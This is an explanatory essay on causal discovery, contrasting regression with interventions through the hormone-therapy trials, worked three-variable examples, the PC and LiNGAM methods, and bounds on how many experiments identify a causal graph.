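# Causal discovery by intervention versus curve fitting: why agents should learn causal structure from experiments

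## Predicting a variable and predicting the effect of changing it

Causal discovery means finding out which variables in a system affect which others. The evidence can come from observational data, which record a system that nobody was manipulating for the study, or from experiments, in which somebody sets a variable and observes what changes. In curve fitting, an analyst chooses a function that predicts one variable from others in recorded data, most often by regression, and makes no claim about what causes what. The function may predict very well as long as the system runs as before, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to change the system, and the history of hormone therapy is a standard example.

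Between 1982 and 1992, US prescriptions for menopausal hormones more than doubled, partly because the hormones seemed to protect the heart. Observational studies had repeatedly found less coronary heart disease among women who took them than among women who did not. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that a 1998 meta-analysis of these studies found a relative risk of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.84) for users of estrogen with progestin, which is about a third lower than the risk for non-users.

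The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, then ran the experiment. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002) reports on 16,608 women randomly assigned to take a daily tablet of the two hormones or a placebo. Over an average of 5.2 years, the hormone group had more coronary heart disease, with 37 cases per 10,000 women per year against 30 in the placebo group. The hazard ratio (roughly, the ratio of the two rates) was 1.29. Its ordinary 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.63, but widens to 0.85 to 1.97 after adjustment for the investigators' repeated looks at the data. The trial is therefore better evidence that the tablets failed to protect the heart than that they damaged it. Even the wider interval lies just above the whole range from the observational studies.

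Researchers have argued ever since about age and timing, because the women in the trial were 63 on average and many were long past menopause. Rossouw and colleagues (2007), in *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, pooled the Initiative's two hormone trials and found a hazard ratio of 0.76 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.28 for women twenty or more years past it, though the trend did not meet their criterion for significance. In November 2025, the US health department announced that regulators would start removing the boxed warnings from these drugs and recommend starting treatment early. Swain (2026), in *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk*, reported on a long-term study in which women aged 45 to 59 on the therapy had no higher risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death.

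Researchers differ on why the observational studies disagreed with the trial. Hardt and Recht (2021), in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, point to socioeconomic status. If better-off women take hormones more often and also have healthier hearts for other reasons, users will look protected even if the tablets don't protect them. Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, put more weight on which women and which years the researchers had compared. They analyzed records from the observational Nurses' Health Study as a sequence of trials, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. The hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up, close to what the Initiative found. The records could therefore give something near the experiment's answer, but Hernán and colleagues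 were able to copy the experiment's design and check their results against it, which the earlier researchers could not do.

### Seeing and setting

Let X stand for whether a woman takes hormones and Y for whether she develops heart disease. A regression of Y on X estimates E[Y | X = x], the average of Y among women with X = x. Restricting the average to those women is called conditioning. An experiment estimates E[Y | do(X = x)], the average Y would have if someone set X to x for every woman, regardless of its usual causes. Setting X this way is called an intervention, and the "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

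The two averages can be equal, but they often differ. The best-known reason is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. In a toy population described by Hardt and Recht, the confounder is exercise. Half the people exercise, and none of them is overweight or has heart disease. Among the rest, one in three is overweight and, independently, one in three has heart disease, so the rate of heart disease in the whole population is 1/6. The rate is 1/3 among overweight people, since none of them exercises, and 2/15 among people of normal weight, so a regression of heart disease on weight would show a gap of 20 percentage points. But weight has no effect on heart disease in this population. If somebody made everyone overweight, or made everyone thin, without changing their exercise habits, the rate would stay at 1/6.

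Reverse causation can produce a misleading correlation without a third variable. In another population from the same book, a third of the people are overweight, half of those people exercise because they are overweight, and nobody else exercises. Everyone who exercises is therefore overweight, compared with one in five of those who do not. An analyst who regressed weight on exercise might conclude that exercise causes weight gain. If a government made everybody exercise, a third of the population would still be overweight.

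Selection bias is a misleading pattern that arises when the variables under study affect which cases are recorded. Hardt and Recht's example is Berkson's paradox. Suppose two diseases are independent, each affects one person in ten, and people are in hospital only if they have at least one of them. In the hospital's records, every patient without the first disease has the second, but only one in ten patients with the first disease has the second. A curve fitted to these records would suggest that the first disease strongly protects against the second, although curing the first would have no effect on the second.

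More data does not help with any of this. With a million hospital records, the analyst would just get a more precise estimate of the same misleading difference.

### An intervention replaces an equation

These examples are easier to handle with two pieces of notation. A causal graph is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from X to Y says that X directly affects Y. A structural causal model adds, for each variable, an equation that computes it from its direct causes and noise. Hardt and Recht suggest thinking of the model as a short program that generates the population, one assignment at a time. A model with two variables might be:

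X := U

Y := 2X + V

U and V are independent, normally distributed noise terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The graph is a single arrow, X → Y. The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left. Rearranging the second line into X = (Y − V)/2 is correct algebra, but the resulting equation doesn't describe what produces X.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation and keeps the rest. Under do(X = 3), the equation for X becomes X := 3, the equation for Y stays the same, and Y averages 6. Under do(Y = 6), the equation for Y becomes Y := 6 and the equation for X stays the same, so X still averages 0. In the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow into the variable being set and keeps the arrows out of it. Conditioning deletes no arrows, and someone who only observes Y = 6 learns something about X, because high values of Y mostly come from high values of X.

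| What happens | Average of the other variable |
|---|---|
| Someone observes X = 3 | Y averages 6 |
| Someone sets X = 3 | Y averages 6 |
| Someone observes Y = 6 | X averages 2.4 |
| Someone sets Y = 6 | X averages 0 |

X causes Y and nothing else connects them, so observing a value of X and setting X to that value give the same prediction for Y. A regression of X on Y has a slope of 0.4 and is good for predicting X from Y, but setting Y does not change X.

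A randomized trial is an intervention in this sense. Ordinarily, whether a woman takes hormones depends on her income, her health and her doctor's opinion, through some unknown equation. The investigators replace that equation with a coin toss. Nothing about the woman affects the toss, so her treatment and her heart health have no common cause. Chance imbalances between the groups remain, but they shrink as the trial grows.

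The calculation also assumes that the other equations stay the same, which *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams* (2019) calls invariance or modularity. Real experiments satisfy this assumption only approximately. A woman who knows she is taking hormones may change her habits or see her doctor more often, which is why the Initiative used a placebo. But clinic gynaecologists still learned which treatment 3,444 women in the hormone group were receiving, mainly to manage bleeding, compared with only 548 in the placebo group. The investigators controlled only the assignment, and by the time of their report 42% of the hormone group had stopped taking the tablets. When Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues excluded each woman's data from six months after she stopped complying onward, the hazard ratio for heart disease rose from 1.29 to 1.51. That figure is closer to the effect of actually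 taking the drug, but excluding the data gives up some of the protection of randomization, because the women themselves decided whether to stop.

### Which questions need an experiment

Hardt and Recht distinguish between asking whether 16-year-old drivers have more accidents than 18-year-old drivers and asking whether raising the legal driving age by two years would reduce deaths.

An insurer setting next year's premiums only needs to predict claims, and regression suits that task. The insurer does not need to know whether 18-year-olds differ from younger drivers because of age itself or because they have had more practice. Any stable correlation will do, as long as next year's drivers resemble this year's. Much of the practical success of machine learning comes from this kind of prediction, in which conditions do not change.

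A legislature has the harder problem of estimating one known effect. It knows which variable it would change and which outcome it cares about. If practice explains the difference, then a higher driving age may just produce inexperienced drivers who are 18. An experiment would settle the matter, but analysts can sometimes do without one. If they have recorded the direct causes of X, which can be written Z, they can estimate the effect within each group of cases that share a value of Z and then average over the groups:

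P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z), summing over the values z.

In the toy population where exercise drives both weight and heart disease, the formula gives the right answer for people of normal weight. Half the population does not exercise and has heart disease at a rate of 1/3, and the other half exercises and has none, so the average is 1/6. The formula cannot be used for overweight people because it needs the rate of heart disease among overweight people who exercise, and the population has none. In principle, an experimenter could get that data by making some exercisers overweight.

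The formula also works only if the analyst adjusts for the right variables. Adjusting for a confounder removes a false association. Adjusting for a variable on the path from X to Y removes part of the real effect, and adjusting for a common consequence of X and Y creates an association where there was none, as in the hospital example. Since all three kinds of variable may look alike in a table of correlations, the analyst must already know a good deal about the causal graph.

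Causal discovery is the task of learning the whole graph when it is unknown. No variable is designated as the cause or the outcome, and the number of possible graphs grows very fast with the number of variables. Three variables allow 25 directed graphs without cycles, and five allow 29,281. With observational data and tests of independence, an analyst can usually narrow the possibilities only to a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. An analyst who identifies a single graph and its equations can predict the effect of any intervention on the system, including ones nobody had thought of when the data were collected.

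### Agents that experiment, and how to score them

Much recent work gives this last task to an agent, a language model that acts in repeated steps. In *CausaLab*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the agent starts from past measurements of a simulated crystal, proposes a causal graph, and requests an experiment, such as setting the crystal's radiation to a chosen value. It revises its graph using the new measurements and requests another experiment, until it submits an answer or runs out of its allowance. These experiments are shift interventions, which reset a variable's baseline but leave its usual causes acting on it, whereas do(X = x) overrides those causes.

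Because the researchers wrote the hidden model, they can compare the agent's graph with the true one. Suppose the true graph has three arrows: radiation → temperature, radiation → conductivity and temperature → frequency. An agent proposes four arrows. It gets both arrows from radiation right, reverses the arrow between temperature and frequency, and adds a false one from conductivity to frequency.

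Edge F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of proposed arrows that are correct, here 2 out of 4. Recall is the share of true arrows that the agent found, here 2 out of 3. This gives an F1 score of about 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural Hamming distance counts the arrows that are missing, extra or reversed, so lower is better. Here it is 2, from one reversed arrow and one extra arrow. The reversal adds one to the distance, but it lowers both precision and recall because the agent proposed a false arrow and missed a true one.

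A more cautious agent that proposed only the two correct arrows would do better on both measures, with an F1 of 0.8 and a distance of 1. Random guesses can also score above zero on F1, especially when the true graph has many arrows. In the dense graphs of the *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), another test for language-model agents, randomly drawn graphs have an average F1 of about 0.24, so a score of 0.3 there would be only slightly better than chance.

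Both measures also weight all arrows equally, although some arrows matter more than others to someone who wants to act on the graph. The cautious agent left out only the arrow temperature → frequency. An engineer using its graph would wrongly expect the frequency to stay the same after a change in either temperature or radiation.

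## Three causal graphs that fit the same data equally well

Outside a simulation, an analyst doesn't know the true causal graph and can only check which graphs fit the recorded data. Several graphs may fit equally well but imply different effects of changing the system. An example with three variables shows how.

Let X, Y and Z be Gaussian (normally distributed) variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is 0.8 between X and Y, 0.5 between Y and Z, and 0.4 between X and Z. Each of the following structural causal models, with independent Gaussian noise terms U, V and W, produces exactly these means, variances and correlations.

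| Graph | Equations | Noise variances |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | X := U, Y := 0.8X + V, Z := 0.5Y + W | U 1, V 0.36, W 0.75 |
| X ← Y → Z | Y := V, X := 0.8Y + U, Z := 0.5Y + W | U 0.36, V 1, W 0.75 |
| X ← Y ← Z | Z := W, Y := 0.5Z + V, X := 0.8Y + U | U 0.36, V 0.75, W 1 |

In X → Y → Z, the variance of Y is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1. X affects Z only through Y, so the correlation between X and Z is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In X ← Y → Z, Y affects both X and Z, which don't affect each other. In X ← Y ← Z, Z affects X through Y. The same multiplication gives a correlation of 0.4 in both cases. Means, variances and correlations fully determine a joint Gaussian distribution, so no statistic computed from the records can distinguish between these models.

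The graph X → Y ← Z does not fit the data. It makes X and Z separate causes of Y with no other connection between them, so they would be independent and their correlation would be 0, whatever the weights on the arrows.

### Predicting Y and changing Y

Suppose an analyst wants to predict Y. A regression on X alone has a weight of 0.8 and an R² of 0.64, which means that it accounts for 64% of the variance of Y. If the analyst adds Z, the weights b (on X) and c (on Z) have to satisfy two equations:

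b + 0.4c = 0.8

0.4b + c = 0.5

The solution is b = 0.714 and c = 0.214, and R² rises to 0.679. The improvement would persist in new records from the same system.

Suppose somebody wants to raise Y, and the true graph is X → Y → Z. Setting Z does nothing to Y, but the larger regression would lead them to expect Y to rise by 0.214 for every unit of Z. The regression on X alone happened to give X's true effect on Y, 0.8, but adding Z lowered the estimate to 0.714. Z helps to predict Y because Y causes it, and the regression gives Z some of the weight that belongs to X.

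| If the true graph is | Raising X by 1 changes Y by | Raising Z by 1 changes Y by |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.8 | 0 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0 | 0 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0 | 0.5 |

The regression with the better fit matches none of these rows. More records would only give more precise estimates of 0.714 and 0.214. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026), a review of the field, works through the effect of the first variable on the last in the same three graphs, with arbitrary weights. In the example here, setting X one unit higher changes Z by 0.4 if the graph is X → Y → Z and does not change Z if it is either of the other two.

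### What equivalent graphs share

The three graphs have a conditional independence in common. X and Z are conditionally independent given Y if, among cases with the same value of Y, knowing X is no help in predicting Z. For Gaussian variables this happens exactly when the partial correlation is zero:

(0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0

In X → Y → Z, X influences Z only through Y, so X gives no further information about Z once Y is known. In X ← Y → Z, X and Z are dependent only because Y influences both, so the same is true. In X → Y ← Z, Y is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. X and Z are independent in the whole population but dependent among cases with the same Y, much as two unrelated diseases became related among hospital patients.

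Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved around 1990 that two graphs of any size are Markov equivalent if and only if they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (Yang, Katcoff and Uhler, 2018) restates this theorem, then shows that experiments can shrink the equivalence classes. The three graphs in the example all connect X with Y and Y with Z, and none has a collider. X → Y ← Z connects the same pairs but has a collider, so it is in a different class, of which it is the only member. For that graph, independence tests on observational data are enough to find every arrow.

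Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) note in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* that Markov equivalent graphs with linear equations and Gaussian noise can also produce exactly the same distributions. An analyst who knows only that the system is linear and Gaussian therefore cannot use the data to choose between such graphs.

### Faithfulness

Six more graphs can reproduce the example's correlations, namely all those with an arrow between every pair of variables. One of them has these equations:

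X := U

Z := 0.4X + W

Y := 0.714X + 0.214Z + V

With suitable noise variances, this model gives correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Here the larger regression has the right weights, and setting Z one unit higher raises Y by 0.214. X and Z are still conditionally independent given Y, but only because the positive association from the arrow between them happens to cancel exactly the negative association created by holding their common effect Y fixed.

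Analysts usually exclude such models by assuming faithfulness, which means that every conditional independence in the distribution follows from the graph's arrows rather than from effects that happen to cancel. Nine of the 25 possible graphs on three variables fit the example's correlations, and assuming faithfulness reduces these to three.

The usual defence of the faithfulness assumption is that exact cancellation is extremely unlikely. *Causal Structure Learning* (Squires and Uhler, 2022) gives an example in which one variable affects another along two paths. The effects cancel only if the products of the weights along each path sum to exactly zero, which has probability zero when the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. But in a small sample, a sum of 0.0015 may look the same as zero. Guarantees for finite samples therefore need strong faithfulness, which requires every real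 dependence to be larger than some minimum. Squires and Uhler point out that a large share of the possible weights can violate this condition.

Near-cancellation can also lead an analyst to infer the wrong direction for an arrow. Peters and colleagues describe a system in which X affects Z both directly and through Y, and the two effects cancel, so X and Z are independent. The graph X → Y ← Z generates the same distribution without any cancellation. An analyst who assumed faithfulness would choose that graph and conclude that Z causes Y, when Y causes Z.

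### The PC algorithm on this example

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, turns these ideas into a procedure. Given the exact correlations in the example, it runs as follows.

1. The algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables.
2. It tests each pair for independence. None of the three correlations is zero, so all the lines stay.
3. It tests each pair again with the third variable held fixed. The partial correlation is 0.76 for X and Y given Z, and 0.33 for Y and Z given X, so those lines stay. For X and Z given Y it is 0. The algorithm removes the line between X and Z and records that Y separated them.
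4. It looks for colliders. X and Z both connect to Y and not to each other, so Y could be one. But holding a collider fixed would make X and Z dependent, and here holding Y fixed made them independent, so Y is not a collider.
5. It gives a direction to any remaining line that can point only one way without creating a new collider or a cycle. Neither line qualifies.

The output is X — Y — Z, a graph without arrowheads that represents the equivalence class. If X and Z had been uncorrelated, the algorithm would have removed the line between them in step 2 without conditioning on Y, then drawn both arrows into Y in step 4. In larger graphs, finding one collider often determines the direction of other lines. Suppose the algorithm has found A → B ← C, and B also has a line to D, which connects to neither A nor C. An arrow from D to B would create another collider, which step 4 would have found,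 so the arrow must run from B to D.

The tests are unreliable on finite samples. With only 20 records, a standard test at the 5% level would miss the partial correlation of 0.33 between Y and Z more often than not, and the algorithm would then delete a true connection. When there are many variables, the algorithm may have to hold many of them fixed at once, which Peters and colleagues consider difficult in practice unless the variables are Gaussian or have some other convenient form. Ni adds that listing the variables in a different order can change the graph that PC returns from a finite sample.

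PC also assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the observed ones. Suppose the true equation for Y gives X a weight of only 0.3, and a hidden common cause of X and Y supplies the other 0.5 of their correlation. Z still depends on Y alone, so X and Z are still conditionally independent given Y, and every PC test gives the same result. But setting X now changes Y by 0.3 per unit instead of 0.8. The FCI algorithm allows for hidden common causes, but it leaves more of the graph undecided.

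### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a more general limit. They sort questions about a system into three layers. Layer 1 covers what people will observe, and layer 2 covers what an intervention would do. Layer 3 covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have survived with treatment.

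For a given system, a higher layer collapses to a lower one if every structural causal model that matches the system on the lower layer also matches it on the higher layer. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, an analyst could correctly compute the effect of every intervention from any such model that fits the observational distribution. By the causal hierarchy theorem, the layers almost never collapse.

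"Almost never" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability 0 of showing a collapse. Exceptions exist between layers 2 and 3. For example, if X is a coin toss and Y always copies X, experiments are enough to determine every counterfactual. There are no exceptions between layers 1 and 2, because for every model, Bareinboim and colleagues can construct another with the same observational distribution but different effects of intervention.

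If the observed variables depend on one another, the construction replaces all the arrows between them with one hidden cause that sets them all. The data look the same, but no observed variable affects any other. If the observed variables are independent, the construction instead has to include an effect that doesn't show in the data, as in one of the chapter's examples. Let X be whether a patient receives a treatment and Y whether the patient recovers. In one model, two separate coin tosses determine X and Y, and the treatment has no effect.

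In the other model, two hidden coin tosses determine each patient's type. Patients receive the treatment only if their coins match. Those whose first coin is heads recover anyway. Those with tails and then heads would recover if treated, but their coins don't match, so they never receive the treatment. In both models, a quarter of the patients fall into each combination of treatment and recovery, so the treatment looks useless. If a doctor treated everybody, the recovery rate would stay at 1/2 in the first model and rise to 3/4 in the second.

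Bareinboim and colleagues stress that they have not proved causal inference impossible. The theorem concerns the full set of interventional facts, so particular effects may still be computable from observational data. "Almost never" describes models drawn from a smooth distribution, not how often working scientists go wrong. Most importantly, the theorem compares a system with every possible model of the same variables, and an analyst with good reason to exclude most of those models may be able to draw causal conclusions from observation.

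Excluding models requires a justification, though. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a topological version of the theorem and concluded that assumptions strong enough to license causal inferences in general cannot be verified statistically, even in principle. They also describe a class of models with linear equations, non-Gaussian noise, and no hidden common causes. Observational data identify every model in this class, meaning that the data determine it uniquely given these assumptions and unlimited samples.

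### Direction from the shape of the noise

That class, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM), comes from 2006 work by Shohei Shimizu and colleagues. It underlies a serious objection to the claim that finding causes takes experiments. The objection is that the example of X, Y and Z is hard only because its noise is Gaussian and its equations are linear. If either feature were different, observation alone may reveal the direction of every arrow.

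For example, let X and N be independent coin tosses, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y := X + N. Y is then −2, 0 or 2. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1, and the residual, the part of Y that the regression leaves over, is N. It is +1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the value of X.

Regressing X on Y gives a slope of 1/2. When Y is 2, X must be 1, so the residual X − Y/2 is 0. The residual is also 0 when Y is −2, but it is +1 or −1 when Y is 0. It is uncorrelated with Y, as in any least-squares regression, but its spread depends on Y. So the data fit a model in which X causes Y with independent additive noise, but not one in which Y causes X with independent additive noise.

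This difference disappears only when the noise is Gaussian, in which case a linear model fits equally well in either direction. In the reverse regression, Y and the residual are both linear combinations of the same two noise terms. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two such combinations can be independent only if the terms they share are Gaussian.

With more variables, *DirectLiNGAM* (2011) finds the causal order one variable at a time. It looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals when the others are regressed on it, puts that variable next in the order, subtracts its contribution from the rest and repeats. If the three-variable example had the graph X → Y → Z and non-Gaussian noise, the method would select X, then Y, then Z. The analyst would then know from observation alone that setting X one unit higher raises Z by 0.4.

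Additive-noise models don't require linearity. They have the form Y := f(X) + N, with N independent of X, and the noise may be Gaussian. Suppose that X is Gaussian with mean 0 and Y := X² + N. If an analyst fits the right curve for Y, the residual is N, which doesn't depend on X. In the reverse direction, positive and negative values of X are equally likely at every Y, so the best prediction of X is always 0 and the residual is X itself. That residual depends on Y, because X is usually near 3 or −3 when Y is near 9 and usually much closer to 0 when Y is near 0, so X can't be written as a function of Y plus independent noise.

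Peters and colleagues proved that the causal direction in additive-noise models can usually be identified from observational data. If X and the noise are both Gaussian, the direction is ambiguous only when f is linear. Other distributions add a few narrow families of exceptions. They also extended the result from pairs of variables to whole graphs, under mild conditions. The example of X, Y and Z is a rare exception within this class of models, so it does not follow that observational data can never be used to determine which way an arrow points.

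### When the assumptions fail

The results hold only if the equations have the assumed form, and a good fit does not establish that they do. Suppose a barometer X records the air pressure H exactly, and pressure also affects the amount of rain, Y := H + N, with non-Gaussian H and N. An analyst without a separate record of the pressure will find that Y = X + N, with a residual independent of X. LiNGAM will infer that the barometer causes the rain, and more data will only strengthen the evidence for this, even though setting the barometer's needle by hand would not change the rain.

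An analyst can sometimes tell from the data that neither simple model is right. For example, if X and Y each combine a hidden coin toss with a toss of their own, the residuals depend on the predictor whichever variable is used to predict the other. *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* (2026) confirms that the standard two-variable test cannot generally find the direction when the same noise enters several variables. Newer methods can handle some hidden confounding, but only under other restrictions. According to *Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Unobserved Confounding* (2024), the BANG method can recover the causal order and all the effects as long as no confounder acts on both a variable and one of its direct causes.

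Causal direction can be hard to identify even without hidden causes. Ni warns that noise close to Gaussian carries little information about direction in a finite sample, even if every assumption holds exactly. Additive-noise methods also need a good curve fit, because a poor one can leave residuals that depend on the cause even when the model has the right direction. These methods can also fail if X affects Y through an unrecorded intermediate variable, because two additive-noise steps in a row don't always combine into one. For categorical variables, if nothing restricts the equations or the noise, an analyst can always write one model in which X causes Y and another in which Y causes X that reproduce the same table of counts.

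An analyst may still have good grounds for choosing one of these models. If physics or earlier experiments suggest that noise adds to the effect, and all the important common causes have been measured, the residuals are evidence about which variable is the cause. But the support for these assumptions comes from outside the dataset.

### Variances that reveal the answer

Observational data also identify the graph, even in a linear Gaussian system, if every noise term has the same variance. A variable without causes varies only through its own noise, while the others also vary with their causes, so the variable with the smallest variance has no causes. The analyst can then remove its contribution to the other variables and find the next one in the causal order the same way. In the X, Y and Z example, the noise variances are unequal under all three graphs, so the method does not apply.

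The method's result also depends on the units of measurement. Switching from kilograms to grams multiplies a variance by a million and can move a variable from the start of the inferred order to the end, even though the system has not changed.

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) found that this dependence on units had distorted tests of causal discovery algorithms. Researchers usually test these algorithms on simulated data, drawing the weight on each arrow at random, often between 0.5 and 2 in size. Variance then tends to increase from causes to effects. In the paper's simulations, agreement between the order of the variances and the causal order averaged above 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

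They then wrote a deliberately crude algorithm that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On the simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading algorithms that search for a graph by continuous optimization. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances did far worse, and neither NOTEARS nor GOLEM recovered the true graph or even its equivalence class. PC and DirectLiNGAM do not use the scale of the data, so this criticism does not apply to them. In a real dataset of protein measurements, the agreement between variance and causal order was only 0.57.

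Rescaling leaves some traces of how the data were made. In a simulated chain of variables, the correlation between neighbours tends to grow from cause to effect, because each variable passes on the variance that has built up before it. Reisach and colleagues showed that guessing that causation runs in the direction of growing correlation beats chance even on rescaled data. Between X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z, their rule would choose the second, since the correlation is 0.5 between Z and Y and 0.8 between Y and X. That guess relies on how benchmark designers usually draw their weights, so an analyst studying a real system would have no reason to trust it.

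## How experiments tell the graphs apart, and how many are needed

In the three-variable example, one experiment that sets Y is enough to find the true graph. Under do(Y = 2), each of X and Z changes only if Y causes it. The table gives the averages of the other two variables under this experiment and two alternatives.

| True graph | Set Y = 2 | Set X = 2 | Set Z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | X 0, Z 1.0 | Y 1.6, Z 0.8 | X 0, Y 0 |
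| X ← Y → Z | X 1.6, Z 1.0 | Y 0, Z 0 | X 0, Y 0 |
| X ← Y ← Z | X 1.6, Z 0 | Y 0, Z 0 | X 0.8, Y 1.0 |

Setting X is less useful. If Y rises to 1.6, the graph must be X → Y → Z, but if Y stays at 0, either of the other two graphs could be true. Similarly, setting Z can identify only X ← Y ← Z.

For the experiment on Y, 25 measurements are enough, because the standard error of each average is then at most 0.2 and the averages to be told apart differ by at least 1.0. The experimenter doesn't need to know the weights on the arrows either. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2012) distinguishes the same three graphs by drawing Y's value at random in each case and then testing whether X and Z are independent of it. X is independent of the randomized Y only in X → Y → Z, and Z only in X ← Y ← Z.

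Setting Y would also distinguish the three graphs from the unfaithful model, in which X and Z both affect Y and the associations cancel. Y has no effects in that model, so the averages of X and Z would both stay at 0, which cannot happen in any of the three graphs.

### Hidden common causes

Now suppose that X does not affect Y, and that a hidden variable H with variance 1 causes both:

X := 0.894H + U

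Y := 0.894H + V

Z := 0.5Y + W

With suitable noise variances, the correlations are again 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Under do(Y = 2), X stays at 0 and Z rises to 1.0, as in X → Y → Z, so the experiment that separated the first three graphs cannot separate these two. Setting X does separate them, because under do(X = 2), Y rises to 1.6 if X causes Y and stays at 0 if H produces the whole correlation.

Randomizing X removes H from the equation for X, just as the coin toss in the hormone trial removed income and health from the choice of treatment. H still affects Y, but cases with a high X now have the same average H as cases with a low X, so any remaining association between X and Y must come from X's effect on Y. The experimenter doesn't need to measure H or even suspect that it exists.

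However, randomizing X also removes the influence of its ordinary causes. If Y is independent of a randomized X, then X does not affect Y, but Y may affect X or the two may be unconnected. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, note that intervening on a variable reveals its effects but hides its causes. Experimenters therefore usually have to combine several experiments, or combine an experiment with observational data.

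### Interventional equivalence classes

In *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, Hauser and Bühlmann (2011) worked out which graphs a given set of experiments can distinguish. They call the variables manipulated in an experiment its target, and treat passive observation as an experiment with an empty target. Two graphs are interventionally equivalent if, for every target, deleting all arrows into the target's variables from both graphs leaves them Markov equivalent.

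In the example, deleting the arrows into Y leaves only Y → Z in the first graph, both arrows in the second, and only Y → X in the third. The remaining arrows connect different pairs of variables in each graph, so observation plus an experiment on Y separates all three. Deleting the arrows into X leaves both arrows in X → Y → Z but only a single arrow between Y and Z in each of the other two graphs, so those two remain equivalent.

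More experiments can only split an equivalence class further, provided that each variable is left alone in at least one of them. Observational data always meet this condition. If the condition fails, experimenters can lose information that observation would have given them. For example, someone who always randomizes the first of two variables cannot distinguish a graph in which the second causes the first from a graph with no arrow.

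Hauser and Bühlmann also give a rule for when an experiment determines an arrow's direction. If an arrow connects two variables and some experiment sets exactly one of them, the arrow's direction is identified. That direction may then reveal the directions of other arrows.

If nine variables are connected in a row with no colliders, the class contains nine graphs, because any variable can be the source, with all arrows pointing away from it. If the experimenter sets variable 5 and both its neighbours move, variable 5 is the source and the whole graph is known. If only variable 4 moves, the source is among variables 6 to 9, so four candidates remain, and every arrow from 6 down to 1 is settled. Setting variable 1 instead would settle the whole graph if variable 1 were the source, but would otherwise leave eight candidates.

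### Counting the experiments

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, proved that N − 1 experiments, each randomizing at most one variable, are enough for an analyst who starts with no knowledge of the graph to determine the causal relations among N variables, for any N above 2.

With eight variables, the experimenter randomizes seven of them, one at a time and in any order. For every pair, at least one experiment randomizes neither variable, and tests on its data show whether an arrow connects them. If an arrow connects A and B, randomizing A shows its direction. The arrow runs from A to B if B varies with A, and from B to A if it does not. The eighth variable needs no experiment because randomizing the other seven settles the direction of all its arrows. The theorem requires at least three variables because,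 with only two, every experiment would randomize one of the pair.

In the worst case, all seven experiments are necessary. Suppose every pair of variables has an arrow between them and the experimenter randomizes effects before causes. After six experiments, two variables have never been randomized, and the data don't determine the direction of the arrow between them. Choosing each variable based on earlier results doesn't lower this number, because for any rule the experimenter follows, there is a graph in which each chosen variable is an effect of all those not yet chosen.

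This procedure takes far fewer experiments than the textbook method of varying one factor while physically holding all the others fixed, because it uses statistical tests instead of physical control. Eberhardt and colleagues calculate that for ten genes with three levels of activity each, the textbook method could take 295,245 experiments, compared with nine under their procedure.

If an experimenter can randomize many variables at once, independently of one another, the number falls much further. Eberhardt and colleagues proved that log₂ N, rounded down, plus 1 is enough, and that some graphs need that many. They classify experiments by what they reveal about a given pair of variables:

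- If the experiment randomizes exactly one of the pair, it tests for an arrow in one direction.
- If it randomizes neither, it tests whether they are connected at all.
- If it randomizes both, it gives no information about that pair.

Each pair of variables needs either a test in each direction, or a test in one direction and a test of whether the two are connected. Four experiments are enough for eight variables.

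| Experiment | Variables randomized |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 4 | None |

The design comes from writing the variables' numbers in binary, from 000 to 111. Experiment 1 randomizes the variables whose first digit is 1, experiment 2 those whose second digit is 1, and experiment 3 those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomizes exactly one of the two.

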